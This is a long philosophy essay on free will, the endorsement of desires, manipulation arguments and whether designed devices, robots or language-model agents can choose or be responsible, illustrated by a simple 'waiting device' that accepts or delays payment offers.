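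Watson asked why a person couldn't be a wanton about her second-order volitions, having several but not caring which of them won. He argued that second-order volitions are just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. We could reply that the woman wants to have her wish to be spontaneous. But this third-order desire would need a fourth-order desire to support it, and so on, much as each inner chooser needed another behind it.

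Even if the regress of desires stopped at the third order, we could still ask why the last desire counted as the person's own voice. Hinchman (2017) discusses this problem in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* under the name "agential authority". Something in a person's psychology must be able to speak for her, and a theory should explain what gives it that standing.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He thought a person could end it by committing herself decisively to one desire, because the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson answered that the commitment is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If it means something more, then the commitment matters rather than the orders of desire.

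Frankfurt later admitted that his talk of resounding was "terribly obscure", as Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He offered a comparison with arithmetic instead. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check her answer, then check the check, for as long as she likes. Stopping because she was bored would be arbitrary, but she has a good reason to stop if she has found no conflict between her results and expects none.

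This explains how stopping can be reasonable, but it explains authority less well. A sum has a right answer, and each check gives evidence of what it is. If there is no right answer about what to want, a person who finds no conflict among her desires has learned only that they are consistent.

By 1992, Frankfurt had come to think that a person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no tendency to change her condition. This requires no further attitude or decision, so the regress never starts.

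The obvious worry is that satisfaction is too easy to achieve. J. David Velleman pointed out that a severely depressed person may not be inclined to change her motives because she isn't inclined to do much at all. Peeters adds that a satisfied person looks a lot like the wanton. Frankfurt did say that the lack of interest in changing must be reflective, but Peeters can't see how doing nothing could be reflective. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the whole approach fails because it relies on a person's attitudes to her own desires. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that critics have often missed Frankfurt's aim of explaining how people avoid being passive about what they care about.

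Frankfurt's account of caring does help with the depressed person. He writes that someone may be willing to flick a crumb off the table but not mind if the desire to do so vanished. If she cares about finishing a novel, she wants to keep wanting to finish it, and she will try to revive the desire if it fades. A severely depressed person may not try to keep or revive any of her desires. However, caring involves another desire about a desire, and we can ask again why that desire should count as her own.

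Frankfurt answers that people can't help caring about some things, such as their children, and that they have to begin from what they care about when they work out what they have reason to do. This is plausible for a parent, but her inability to stop loving her children can't be what gives her love its authority, because the unwilling addict can't stop wanting the drug either. The parent, unlike the addict, is content to be unable to stop, so Frankfurt still needs satisfaction to distinguish the parent from the addict.

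Disowning one side of a conflict can also be bad for people. Sigmund Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman suggests that the Rat Man's illness came from something like the cure Frankfurt recommends for inner conflict. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas a person can disown a desire while fully aware of it. This is a fair answer to the comparison, but it doesn't show that being undivided is always better. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing.

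### Wanting and valuing

Watson's own theory distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, which means thinking it good or worthwhile. For example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees anything good about doing so. The mother places no value on the drowning, not even a small one that her other values outweigh.

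Watson thinks a person can be estranged from a lasting desire in the same way. He compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex would be good in his life but celibacy would be better, so he gives up something he values by abstaining. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to satisfy them. Upbringing can also produce desires that a person doesn't value. Someone may still feel that divorce is out of the question long after she has stopped seeing any justification for staying married.

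Watson explains where values come from by starting with the planner's model of choice. On a view he associates with David Hume, reason only calculates. On a view he takes from Plato, reason also decides what is valuable, and judging something good is already a motive for pursuing it. A planner whose values come from an engineer has only the part of reason that Hume recognised. For Watson, a free agent is one who can act on her evaluations.

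His theory gives a more natural picture of deliberation than Frankfurt's. People usually ask what is most worth doing, rather than surveying their desires and asking which should move them to act. If they reach an answer, they will also want to be moved by the desire to do it. The woman with the 100-dollar offer thinks about the weekend and the payer, and she may never think about her desires.

It also stops the regress at a better place. A person's values don't need a higher desire to approve them, because together they make up the point of view from which she approves or rejects other things. She can reject any one of them by appealing to others, but she can't reject them all at once, because she would have no point of view left from which to do so.

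It can be hard to tell what someone values. Watson suggests looking to the principles and aims they would defend when calm and not deceiving themselves. Huck would probably defend returning Jim to his owner, but few readers think this view reflects his values better than his sympathy does.

Valuing also seems too strict a test. Someone may stay up until three in the morning watching bad films, knowing that it isn't the best use of her night, without feeling that an alien force is making her do it. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson later accepted that people can freely do things they don't value most. Frankfurt could explain such cases more easily, because he came to treat identifying with a desire as accepting it, which doesn't require approving of it. According to a second set of notes, from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), a person can even identify with a desire that she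 considers trivial.

### Policies and the need for reasons

Values leave many questions open. A doctor may think medicine and music are both worth a great deal and still need to settle how much each will count in her life. Bratman thinks people settle such questions by adopting policies. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) begins from three features of adult human beings: they reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as the same agents throughout long projects.

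He combines these features in the idea of a self-governing policy, a general intention about how much weight to give a desire when deliberating. Someone might adopt a policy of giving no weight to her wish for revenge, however strong it becomes. She will still feel the wish, but she won't treat it as a reason.

In Bratman's theory, such a policy has authority because of what it does, not because of its rank. It connects what the person intended last year with what she does today and plans to do next year. On accounts of personal identity in the tradition of John Locke, connections of this kind are part of what makes her one person over time. A policy that helps hold her life together therefore has a better claim to speak for her than a passing craving has. (Ainslie's personal rules also connect a person's choices over time, but they work by making a lapse more costly, whereas Bratman's policies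 determine what she counts as a reason.)

This seems right for the woman who wishes she were more spontaneous. If the wish is a mood, her settled policy of saving represents where she stands. If she has begun to reorganise her life around being less careful with money, the wish does. But people can keep to policies they no longer believe in. A man may keep refusing to borrow money because his father taught him never to, and feel foolish every time. Bratman therefore adds a condition like Frankfurt's satisfaction, which rules out policies that conflict with the person's other policies.

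Bratman also asks whether a planner would still accept the norms of planning if she reflected on them. Keeping one's intentions consistent and stable is generally useful, but that doesn't explain why she should do so on an occasion when it isn't. He answers in *Rational Planning Agency* that these norms track conditions of governing oneself, both at a moment and over time. Someone who didn't care about governing herself could presumably still ask why she should follow them.

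In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that reflection creates a need for reasons. An animal with an impulse to run simply runs, but a person can notice the impulse and ask whether to act on it. Once she has asked, she needs a reason, and the strength of the impulse isn't one. Korsgaard thinks the person finds a reason by asking whether she could act on the impulse and still be someone she values being, such as a friend, a mother or a citizen. She can give up roles like these, but Korsgaard argues that they all depend on her valuing herself as a human being who needs reasons, and that she can't give this up while she continues to act for reasons.

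Frankfurt agrees with Korsgaard about how the problem arises. He imagines a father who has a sudden urge to shoot the son he loves. The urge gives the father the problem of what to do about it, but not even a weak reason to shoot. Frankfurt thinks the father's love solves this problem, whereas Korsgaard looks for principles that any rational agent would have to accept. Frankfurt argues that if morality were only a matter of reasoning correctly, we would respond to sinners as we respond to fools, and we don't. Korsgaard could answer that betraying a principle one lives by is much worse than making a mistake in logic.

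Her theory explains better than the others why the strength of a desire stops being enough once a person reflects. It is less clear that reflection must always end in a reason. The shopper in front of the soup cans can reflect, find no reason to prefer either can, and take one without failing at anything.

Bad actions are a more serious difficulty for Korsgaard's approach. Fritz McDonald objects that it doesn't adequately allow for responsibility for immoral or imprudent acts. If an act is truly a person's own only when it conforms to the principles that make her who she is, then her worst acts seem not to be hers. McDonald suggested that Kantians, including Korsgaard, should consider using Frankfurt's theory of responsibility instead. Korsgaard has replied that a defective action is still an action, as a badly built house is still a house. On this view, bad acts still belong to the person,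 but we then have to explain why a defect doesn't make an act less hers and so partly excuse her.

### A device that approves of its own rule

The engineer can give the waiting device a simple imitation of endorsement. She adds a second routine that, after every ten offers, compares what the device's rule has earned with what the rule "always take the sooner reward" would have earned. If the device's rule did better, the routine stores the word "approved" beside it. Otherwise it deletes the word.

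Suppose every offer is 50 dollars now or 100 dollars in three days. In the first ten, all the payers pay, so the rule earns 1,000 dollars where the rival would have earned 500, and the routine marks the rule "approved". In the next ten, six payers go bankrupt before they pay. The rule earns 400 dollars, the rival would have earned 500, and the routine deletes the mark. When the next offer arrives, the device still waits, because no other part of the program reads the mark.

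On Watson's theory, the mark is not an evaluation, because deleting it has no tendency to change what the device does. He says that if a supposed evaluation never inclined someone to act, in circumstances where it should, we would have to conclude that she didn't really hold it. The disapproval felt by Frankfurt's unwilling addict meets this condition even though it never stops him from taking the drug, because it makes him struggle and might stop him if the craving were weaker.

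The engineer can easily fix this by connecting the mark to the selection, so that the device follows whichever rule earned more over the last ten offers. After the bankruptcies it takes the 50 dollars. Approval now affects what the device does, and the device can withdraw it. The device also no longer treats the 1.5 threshold as fixed, since it can test the rule containing it and stop using that rule. But it can't test the instruction to use whichever rule earns more.

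If satisfaction in Frankfurt's sense is only the lack of any tendency to change, then the original waiting device was more satisfied with its rule than most people ever are with their motives. Frankfurt would say that the device had not reflected and had no higher-order desire to be satisfied with. The improved device comes a little closer, because it keeps its rule only after a comparison that could have gone the other way. Such a comparison may be part of what Frankfurt needs when he says that satisfaction must be reflective, since a person who has considered her motives and left them alone differs from one who never could have changed them.

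The improved device still has nothing at stake if its rule earns less. The engineer could try to imitate caring as well, by having the device protect an approved rule from being overwritten and restore it from a backup if it is damaged. This is uncomfortably close to Frankfurt's description of caring, in which a person wants to keep a desire and acts to preserve it. Most of us would still say that the device doesn't mind losing the rule, whereas a woman who found that she no longer cared about her novel might well mind. Frankfurt doesn't say what minding consists of. If it requires feelings, endorsement depends on something that his account of orders of desire leaves out.

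The device also lacks a standpoint in Watson's sense. If the engineer adds another rival rule, to tell each payer that the money never arrived and collect it twice, the device approves it because it earns more. A woman who noticed that she had come to approve of cheating because it paid would probably be alarmed, and she might ask whether money was the right thing to judge by. She can ask this because she also values honesty and her friends' trust, whereas the device has no other standard with which to criticise the one it uses.

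The device's engineer could give it several standards and let it revise each in light of the others. Whether the device would then have a standpoint of its own depends partly on whether it matters that someone else chose its initial standards.

Bratman would probably be the most generous to such machines. The improved device already has something like a policy governing which rule it uses over time, though it doesn't deliberate, so it has no desires for the policy to give weight to. But suppose the engineer gave a planner stable, revisable policies about how much to count money against promises. If those policies organised its plans from month to month, they would function much like the ones Bratman describes. Since he explains the authority of such policies by their function, he would need some further reason to deny that they represented the planner's own standpoint.

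Korsgaard would be much harder to satisfy. The engineer asked which rule earns more, and the routine only computes the answer. The device never considers whether earning more is a reason to keep a rule. If someone removed the routine, the device would go on selecting without needing a replacement. A person who stepped back and could find no reason for what she was doing would usually be troubled, and she might stop.

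### Acting well without reflecting

People do many things well and freely without reflecting on their motives. A pianist in the middle of a fast passage doesn't ask whether she wants to be moved by her desire to play it, and she would probably stumble if she did. In Bernard Williams's moral example, a man can save only one of several people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams thought the man has "one thought too many" if he has to work out whether morality permits him to save her.

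Frankfurt never claimed that people have to reflect before they act. His 1971 essay mentions people who are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort. In the later lectures, he calls identification with one's own motives the default condition, so people's ordinary motives are their own unless they reject them. People tend to notice this identification only when it fails, as when they feel a wild impulse to jump out of a window.

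The view that we endorse a motive if we don't reject it fits ordinary life, but a dog doesn't reject its motives either. The usual reply is that a pianist could reflect on her motives and the dog could not, and that having this capacity matters more than using it constantly. This reply is a good one as long as the capacity is connected to what she does. If the pianist came to think that she played only to please her father, she might give up recitals. But a smoker who lights cigarettes without noticing may reflect clearly on smoking every January and still light them the same way in February. Her capacity to reflect is intact, but it doesn't govern this habit, so it does little to make the habit free.

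Some critics think that even this gives reflection too large a role. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* builds on Robert Pippin's case against the reflective model and criticises what the model implies about how people should live out their commitments. The critics have a point about attention. A nurse who stays late with a frightened patient should be thinking about the patient, not about whether she is the sort of person she wants to be. Watson's theory is less open to this complaint than Frankfurt's, because the judgments it requires are about what is worth doing. But it may be too demanding in another way, since Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson* mentions the worry that children and people with Alzheimer's disease have trouble meeting its requirements. A four-year-old who gives half her biscuit to a crying friend does something good because she wants to, whether or not she has a view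 about what makes a life worthwhile.

Luther's case is different because he had reflected a great deal before saying he could do no other. List and Rabinowicz take him to mean that he could not have recanted with endorsement. Frankfurt takes the inability more seriously and calls it volitional necessity. The unwilling addict can't resist the drug and has tried everything to change this, whereas Luther couldn't bring himself to recant and was unwilling to become someone who could. His inability expressed what he cared about, so it didn't leave him a bystander to his own act.

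Most habits involve neither Luther's conviction nor the addict's struggle. After a few years of Monday offers, the woman may, in most weeks, wait for the 100 dollars with hardly more reflection than the device. But if a friend asked her what she was saving the money for, and she found she had no good answer, she could start taking the 50.

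## Whether it matters who wrote the rule

A friend's question could lead the woman to drop her habit of waiting, but no question could make the device stop waiting. Many people would say this is because someone programmed the device, whereas the woman makes her own choices. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* applies the same thought to a robot that appears to reason before it acts. The robot may choose, but "only because he is programmed to so choose", and it has no ultimate control over its values or personality.

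The woman, however, didn't choose the genes and upbringing that helped make her a patient person. Some philosophers argue that programming doesn't differ from these influences in any way that matters, and that if determinism is true, none of us is more responsible than a manipulated person would be.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Derk Pereboom's *Living without Free Will* (2001). In each of four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He also always meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character and not from an irresistible desire, he endorses the desire that moves him, and he responds to reasons in a stable, sane pattern. He can also generally regulate what he does in the light of moral reasons. Michael McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises the cases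 along these lines:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him with something like radio signals. They produce his mental states moment by moment, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill.
2. The neuroscientists can't control Plum directly. They programmed him at the beginning of his life to weigh reasons selfishly much of the time, and in his present circumstances this makes it inevitable that he will decide to kill.
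3. Plum has no programmers. His family and community trained him to be just as selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature have made him just as selfish.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible when scientists are producing his every thought. He then asks what could make Plum responsible in the later cases. It seems irrelevant whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the killing. Replacing the scientists with strict parents makes the causes more familiar but gives Plum no more control over them. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the last case either, and that nobody would be if determinism were true.

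Pereboom uses "responsibility" to mean deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong. Someone could accept his conclusion and still think we should blame people when doing so improves their behaviour.

One objection is that the scientists are using Plum for their own ends, whereas the laws of nature have no ends. Pereboom answers that Plum would seem no more responsible for the killing if the same signals came from a machine that had formed by chance. This is a good answer, although the machine still interferes with his brain from outside, and that may be what bothers us.

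### A zygote made for a purpose

Alfred Mele's zygote argument removes the reaching in. He presented it in *Free Will and Luck* (2006) without committing himself to its conclusion.

1. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, knows the laws of nature and the exact state of everything. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years.
2. She works out which arrangement of atoms would grow into a person who brings the event about, and she assembles that zygote in a woman called Mary.
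3. The zygote becomes Ernie. Thirty years later he deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act would be best, and performs it, which causes the event.
4. Ernie seems not to be responsible for this act, because Diana made him so that he would do it.
5. His zygote came about in an unusual way, but this makes no relevant difference between him and anyone else in a deterministic universe.
6. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for what they do.

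Diana never interferes with Ernie's mind. He has a normal childhood, and his abilities are at least as good as most people's. This makes the fifth step hard to deny, but it also weakens the fourth. Another man with the same atoms, conceived in the usual way and raised in the same surroundings, could live a life that matches Ernie's in every detail. It would be strange to blame one of them and not the other because of what Diana wanted thirty years earlier.

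Philosophers also disagree about how much of Ernie's responsibility Diana's plan removes. Gudmunsen (2023) recounts in *Artificial Moral Agency* that Patrick Todd suggested Ernie is not responsible for the one act Diana wanted, which leaves open whether he is responsible for his other actions. Mele described a variant in which Diana wants Ernie to do everything he does.

The engineer has much less control over the waiting device than Diana has over Ernie. The engineer chose the figure of 1.5 but didn't know which offers people would make. So if Ernie is responsible for his act despite Diana's control, we can't conclude that the device doesn't choose just because someone designed it.

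### Being the source of what one is

Galen Strawson's argument needs no manipulators, and it does not depend on determinism. He gave it in several versions, including one in "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994), and it goes roughly as follows:

1. When someone acts for a reason, she does what she does because of the way she is.
2. To be ultimately responsible for the act, she must therefore be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the mental respects that matter.
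3. To be responsible for the way she is, she must have chosen to be that way, and she must have used some values or principles to choose.
4. She must then be responsible for having those values, which means she must have chosen them too, using values she had even earlier.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what she does.

Suppose the woman was a spendthrift at twenty and later made herself patient. She did it because she wanted a flat of her own and was stubborn enough to keep trying, and she didn't choose to be stubborn. She wouldn't have chosen it if a random event in her brain had made her stubborn either, so it doesn't help Strawson's opponents if determinism is false. Believers in agent causation can reject his first premise, because they deny that the way a person is settles what she does.

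McKenna objects that arguments like this assume what they should prove. They require a person to contribute something to her act that had no sufficient cause outside her, which he thinks only restates the incompatibilist's intuition. His objection is fair as a defence of compatibilism, because compatibilists never thought that people had to create themselves and so can reject the second step. But someone who dismisses the device because "someone programmed it" can't easily reject that step, since she is demanding that a real chooser have written its own rule, and the woman doesn't meet that standard either.

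### Accepting that a manipulated person can be responsible

McKenna uses the term "hard-line reply" for the view that a manipulated agent who meets all the right conditions may still be free and responsible. Harry Frankfurt accepts this view and sees no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent, because "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts".

Robert Kane thinks B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* shows what is wrong with Frankfurt's theory. In the novel, the planners of a community condition people from childhood to want only what they can have. They use no coercion or punishment. The citizens are thoroughly satisfied with their motives, and the founder calls the community the freest place on earth. The citizens meet all of Frankfurt's conditions for free will, but Kane thinks they lack free will in a deeper sense, because other people created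 their purposes.

The citizens, like Allison, the brainwashed dog-walker, may seem unfree mainly because they wouldn't respond to new reasons. If they could consider evidence that the planners were cheating them and throw the planners out, their conditioning would look much more like an ordinary upbringing. Frankfurt's conditions don't require agents to be responsive to reasons, so Kane's example still counts against him, but a compatibilist who does require it has a better answer.

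Many compatibilists prefer what McKenna calls a soft-line reply. They agree that the manipulated person is not responsible, but point to some difference between him and an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Several critics, for instance, say that scientists who control Plum moment by moment bypass his agency altogether. McKenna thinks this only postpones the problem, because the incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that Plum has whatever was missing. The rewrite would be impossible if there were a principled reason why nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, but McKenna sees no such reason.

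McKenna therefore takes Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with the one set in an ordinary deterministic world. There, Plum can feel remorse for the killing, or take pride in it. He developed morally as other children do, and he knows what it is to resent a wrong or be grateful for a kindness. McKenna argues that an open-minded person should leave open whether this man is responsible, since an incompatibilist who assumed he wasn't would be taking her conclusion for granted. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, it must also be an open question whether Plum is responsible when the neuroscientists control him.

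McKenna claims no more than this, and he accepts that Pereboom's order has some force too. The weakness of his approach is that most people are undecided about determinism but fairly sure about the radio signals. When two cases are alike, it is usually reasonable to use our verdict on the one we are sure of to help us judge the other. Pereboom argued similarly in 2008 that someone undecided should be willing to learn from the manipulation cases.

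A hard-liner can reply that we are sure Plum isn't to blame only because the story tells us so little about him. When we hear about radio signals, we picture a puppet, not a man who will lie awake afterwards thinking about Ms White. We may also be so ready to blame the scientists that we forget Plum could deserve blame too, just as a hired killer and the person who hired him both do. These points weaken the first case, but probably not enough to make most readers comfortable blaming Plum.

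On the hard line, it doesn't matter that an engineer wrote the waiting device's rule. The device is not a responsible agent because it can't understand a theft or reconsider its rule, and it still couldn't do either if it had formed by accident in a scrapyard.

### Requiring the right history

Other compatibilists think a person's past matters in its own right. Mele argued for this in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she has come to value many things more than philosophy. Their dean hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since they are now alike in every relevant psychological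 respect, he concludes that the difference must be in how they acquired their values.

His condition concerns values that a person can't voluntarily give up or take steps to become able to give up. If something compelled her to have such a value, and she didn't arrange the compulsion herself, the value is not authentically hers. Beth fails this test, but someone who hired a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes could pass it.

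The story of Ann and Beth is persuasive, but the dean both gave Beth new values and destroyed old ones she had thought about and cared for. Much of our sympathy may be for the earlier Beth. Ernie had no earlier self for Diana to override, so we can infer less about him from the story.

Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that people take responsibility for the mechanisms they act on is a historical condition too. They think people normally meet it as they grow up. A boy learns that his choices affect the world, and that other people may fairly resent or thank him for them. He comes to see himself this way because of evidence, not because somebody planted the belief. He doesn't have to approve of every way he makes decisions, and he need never have thought about it in these terms.

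Under this condition, an agent's responsibility can depend on how his designers intervene. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds that Plum is not responsible while scientists directly manipulate him, because the mechanism isn't his own. But if they only programmed him at the start of his life, Fischer accepts that Plum can be responsible, because he has since had years to make the mechanism his own.

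A manipulator could presumably arrange for her victim to see himself as responsible too. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that such a belief would not rest on evidence in the right way. That requirement excludes shortcuts such as implanting the belief directly, but Diana could still meet it by choosing a zygote that would grow up among ordinary people and learn from them.

### Robots whose engineers gave them values

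Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä use Mele's condition to argue that robots can't be morally responsible. They set out the main argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) and defended the view in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (*The Monist*, 2019).

Most arguments against robot responsibility rest on an ability that robots lack, such as feeling or reflection, and engineers then promise to add it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä grant all such abilities for the sake of argument, imagining a robot that is conscious, has emotions, and critically examines its own values. They still think it would not be responsible, because its engineers gave it its character. In this respect, the robot is more like Beth than Ann.

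Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot can't learn all its values from experience, because a robot with no goals would do nothing and so would never learn. Someone has to give it at least one objective, such as a numerical reward to maximise. That objective guides everything it learns, and the robot apparently can't get rid of it. Mele had already considered a devil who creates an agent with values it can't shed. He called these values compelled, even though the agent never had any others.

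A person also begins with drives that she didn't choose, such as hunger and a dislike of pain. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only some kinds of outside shaping undermine autonomy. They give the example of a soldier's son who takes on his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later gives up nearly everything he believed in to work for peace. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing this.

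But the mercenary's story is about what he can do, not where his values came from. His tyrannical father gave him his first values, much as an engineer might give a robot its values. He is saved by being able to use some of his feelings, perhaps his discomfort at bloodshed, to criticise the rest. If a robot could do the same, its history would resemble his. If it couldn't, we could cite the missing ability and leave its history out of the explanation.

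Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that something other than an agent can compel values, which makes their position harder to defend. If evolution can compel values, a parent's love for her child may be compelled, since she can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to have it. Yet we don't usually think she lacks responsibility for what she does out of love. Hakli and Mäkelä could avoid this problem by saying that only agents can compel values, but they would then have to explain why an engineer undermines a robot's autonomy when an unthinking process with the same result would not.

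Gudmunsen offers a way to keep a historical condition without excluding every artificial agent. He thinks design undermines autonomy when the designer's actions are the causal source of what the agent does. An engineer could avoid this by letting an evolutionary process produce the agent's values, so that their source was natural forces rather than her choices.

It is hard to see why this should matter so much. Suppose the engineer starts with a thousand waiting devices that have random thresholds, repeatedly copies the ones that earn the most, and ends up with a device whose threshold is 1.5. Its program is identical to the one she wrote by hand. Gudmunsen needn't call the evolved device autonomous, because he also requires abilities it lacks. But if both devices had those abilities, it would seem arbitrary to call only one of them responsible.

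Fischer's view of Plum suggests a better reply to Hakli and Mäkelä. If an agent can take responsibility for a mechanism that someone else installed at the beginning, so could a robot that lived among people long enough and drew the right conclusions from how they treated it. They might answer that the robot's objective would still be compelled, but then they would have to explain why Plum's programmed selfishness is not compelled too.

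None of this makes it wise to blame present machines for the harm they do. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that what a system does after it has learned often surprises its programmers, so there may be nobody with both the knowledge and the control that responsibility usually requires. The fact that blaming the machine would be convenient for everyone else is not evidence that the machine can be responsible.

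### Systems that rewrite themselves

Perhaps the woman owns her choices because she has changed so much of what she began with. The online essay *Explaining Volition Without Resorting to Free Will* proposes something like this. It treats any chooser as following a function from information to actions. Someone else wrote the computer's function, but a person keeps modifying her own, changing how she will decide next time when an action turns out badly. Eventually her function depends mostly on changes it has made to itself, and the essay suggests that it then makes sense to call the function responsible for its own choices.

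A commenter objected that a self-tuning controller would qualify. Suppose a motor has to keep a rod balanced on its end, like a broom on someone's palm. A common way to control it is to push with a force

u = K₁ × e + K₂ × ∫e dt + K₃ × de/dt,

where e is how far the rod is leaning, the integral adds up how far it has been leaning so far, and de/dt is how fast the lean is changing. An engineer normally sets the three constants. A self-tuning controller adjusts them itself until the rod stays up.

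The essay accepts that this controller owns its choices a little more than one that an engineer tuned, but less than a person does, because a person can also change how she learns, whereas the controller can't change its tuning procedure. This is consistent, and ownership may well come in degrees, but the amount of rewriting seems to be the wrong measure of it.

The engineer could make the waiting device tune its threshold. After each offer, it works out the ratio at which waiting would have broken even, given how often payers have paid so far, and moves its threshold a tenth of the way towards that ratio. If T is the present threshold and r is the break-even ratio, the new threshold is

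0.9 × T + 0.1 × r.

Suppose 60 percent of payers pay, so that r stays at about 1.67. After 50 offers, the gap between the threshold and r is about half a percent of its original size. The threshold is now 1.67, and it would be 1.68 if the engineer had started the device at 5 instead of 1.5. It therefore depends very little on the starting value she typed. But she also wrote the instruction to move the threshold a tenth of the way towards the break-even ratio, and every change came from that instruction.

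She could add another routine that adjusts the tenth, but she would have to write that routine too. Any system that modifies itself likewise starts with some rule that it didn't write. Its first change comes either from that rule or from somewhere else, such as a random fault or another person. The first rule can later disappear completely, but it will still have determined how the rewriting began. A newborn child is in the same position, since she has to start learning in some way before she can change how she learns.

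An agent does not always make its rules more its own by rewriting more of them. If a program replaced all its instructions at random, we would have less reason than before to call them its own. A man might join a cult and remake all his opinions to fit its manual, while his neighbour might think carefully about the values her parents taught her and keep nearly all of them. He has changed himself far more than she has, but most of us would say her values are more her own.

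Another commenter on the essay noted that self-modification is compatible with determinism, so it can't provide the ability to do otherwise that libertarians want. For a compatibilist, the value of self-modification depends on what guides it. The neighbour examined her values and could have rejected some of them if she had found good reason to. The self-tuning controller changes its constants only because the rod keeps falling, and it can't evaluate whether the rod should be balanced at all.

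### Rules people adopt for themselves

A person may also decide not to examine each case. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) develops an idea from Sunstein's earlier work with Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A second-order decision is a decision about how to handle later decisions. People adopt a firm rule, such as never drinking before dinner, or they follow a routine, toss a coin, take small reversible steps, or ask somebody else to decide.

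These strategies differ in when the effort is made and who makes it. A rule may take a lot of thought to choose but little to follow, whereas a coin toss takes little thought at any point. Delegating is easy for the person who delegates, but it may give someone else a hard decision. Sunstein thinks people should try to limit both the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes. Rules are most useful when someone faces many similar decisions.

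Suppose the woman expects to get the same offer on 50 Mondays, and would pay 5 dollars each time to avoid thinking it over. Deciding every week is then as bad for her as losing 250 dollars. If she always waits, she will sometimes lose 50 dollars because a payer fails, when she could have foreseen it with a little thought. If that happens three times in the year, the rule costs her 150 dollars and is worth having, but if it happens six times, the rule costs her 300 and she would do better to think. Sunstein warns against taking such sums too literally, since worry, boredom and guilt can't be measured on the same scale as money.

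Once she has adopted the rule, she may act exactly like the waiting device. When the payer makes the offer on Monday, she immediately says "Thursday". Sunstein says that for some people who live by rules, later decisions become "extremely simple, rigid, even mechanical". She did her deliberating in January, so a brain scan that Monday morning might show very little deliberation.

She still differs from the device because she chose the rule for reasons and can reconsider it. She expected many similar offers and thought most payers were honest, so she has a reason to drop the rule if half of them start defaulting. She might also have chosen what Sunstein calls a presumption, a rule that allows exceptions, and decided to wait unless she heard something worrying about the payer. If she adopted the rule partly to protect herself from temptation, she may refuse to reconsider it on a Monday, with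 the cash in front of her, but be willing to on a Sunday.

This difference doesn't depend on who first thought of the rule. Her mother may have taught her always to wait, and she may have followed the advice for years before considering whether it was any good. If she then kept the rule because she saw the point of it, she adopted it, even though it came from someone else. She may also choose a rule for excellent reasons, forget them, and go on following it long after they have stopped applying. If she no longer responds when circumstances change, having once chosen the rule does little to make her act today freer than the device's.

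She could even buy the waiting device and let it answer the payers for her. She might read the manual, decide that the settings of 1.5 times and seven days suit her, and leave them unchanged. She would then have adopted the engineer's rule for her own reasons, while the device would follow it without having any. If she heard that a payer was about to go bankrupt, she could switch the device off and take the 50 dollars herself.

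## Whether present AI agents choose

The woman could hand her Monday offers to a language-model agent instead of the waiting device. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Tools, a memory and a loop let the agent act over many steps. If it read in her messages that a payer was about to go bankrupt, it could take the 50 dollars. It would probably allow for the train fare and the unpaid bill without anyone writing code about them, and if she asked why it had taken the money, it would give a sensible answer.

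The agent would therefore handle most of the cases that the device failed. Block's lookup table would handle them too, so success alone doesn't show whether the agent chooses. Some philosophers argue that the agent does choose, because we can't explain its behaviour any other way. Researchers have begun to test some of the relevant abilities directly.

### The intentional stance and List's checklist

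Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics, as when we predict where a dropped cup will land. From the design stance, we rely on what the thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we ascribe beliefs and desires to the thing and work out what it should do given them, as when someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations but expects it to protect its queen.

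For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system by definition. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) suggests a more cautious reading, on which successful prediction is only evidence that a system is an agent. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to.

List proposes that a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to think it meets three conditions:

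- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.
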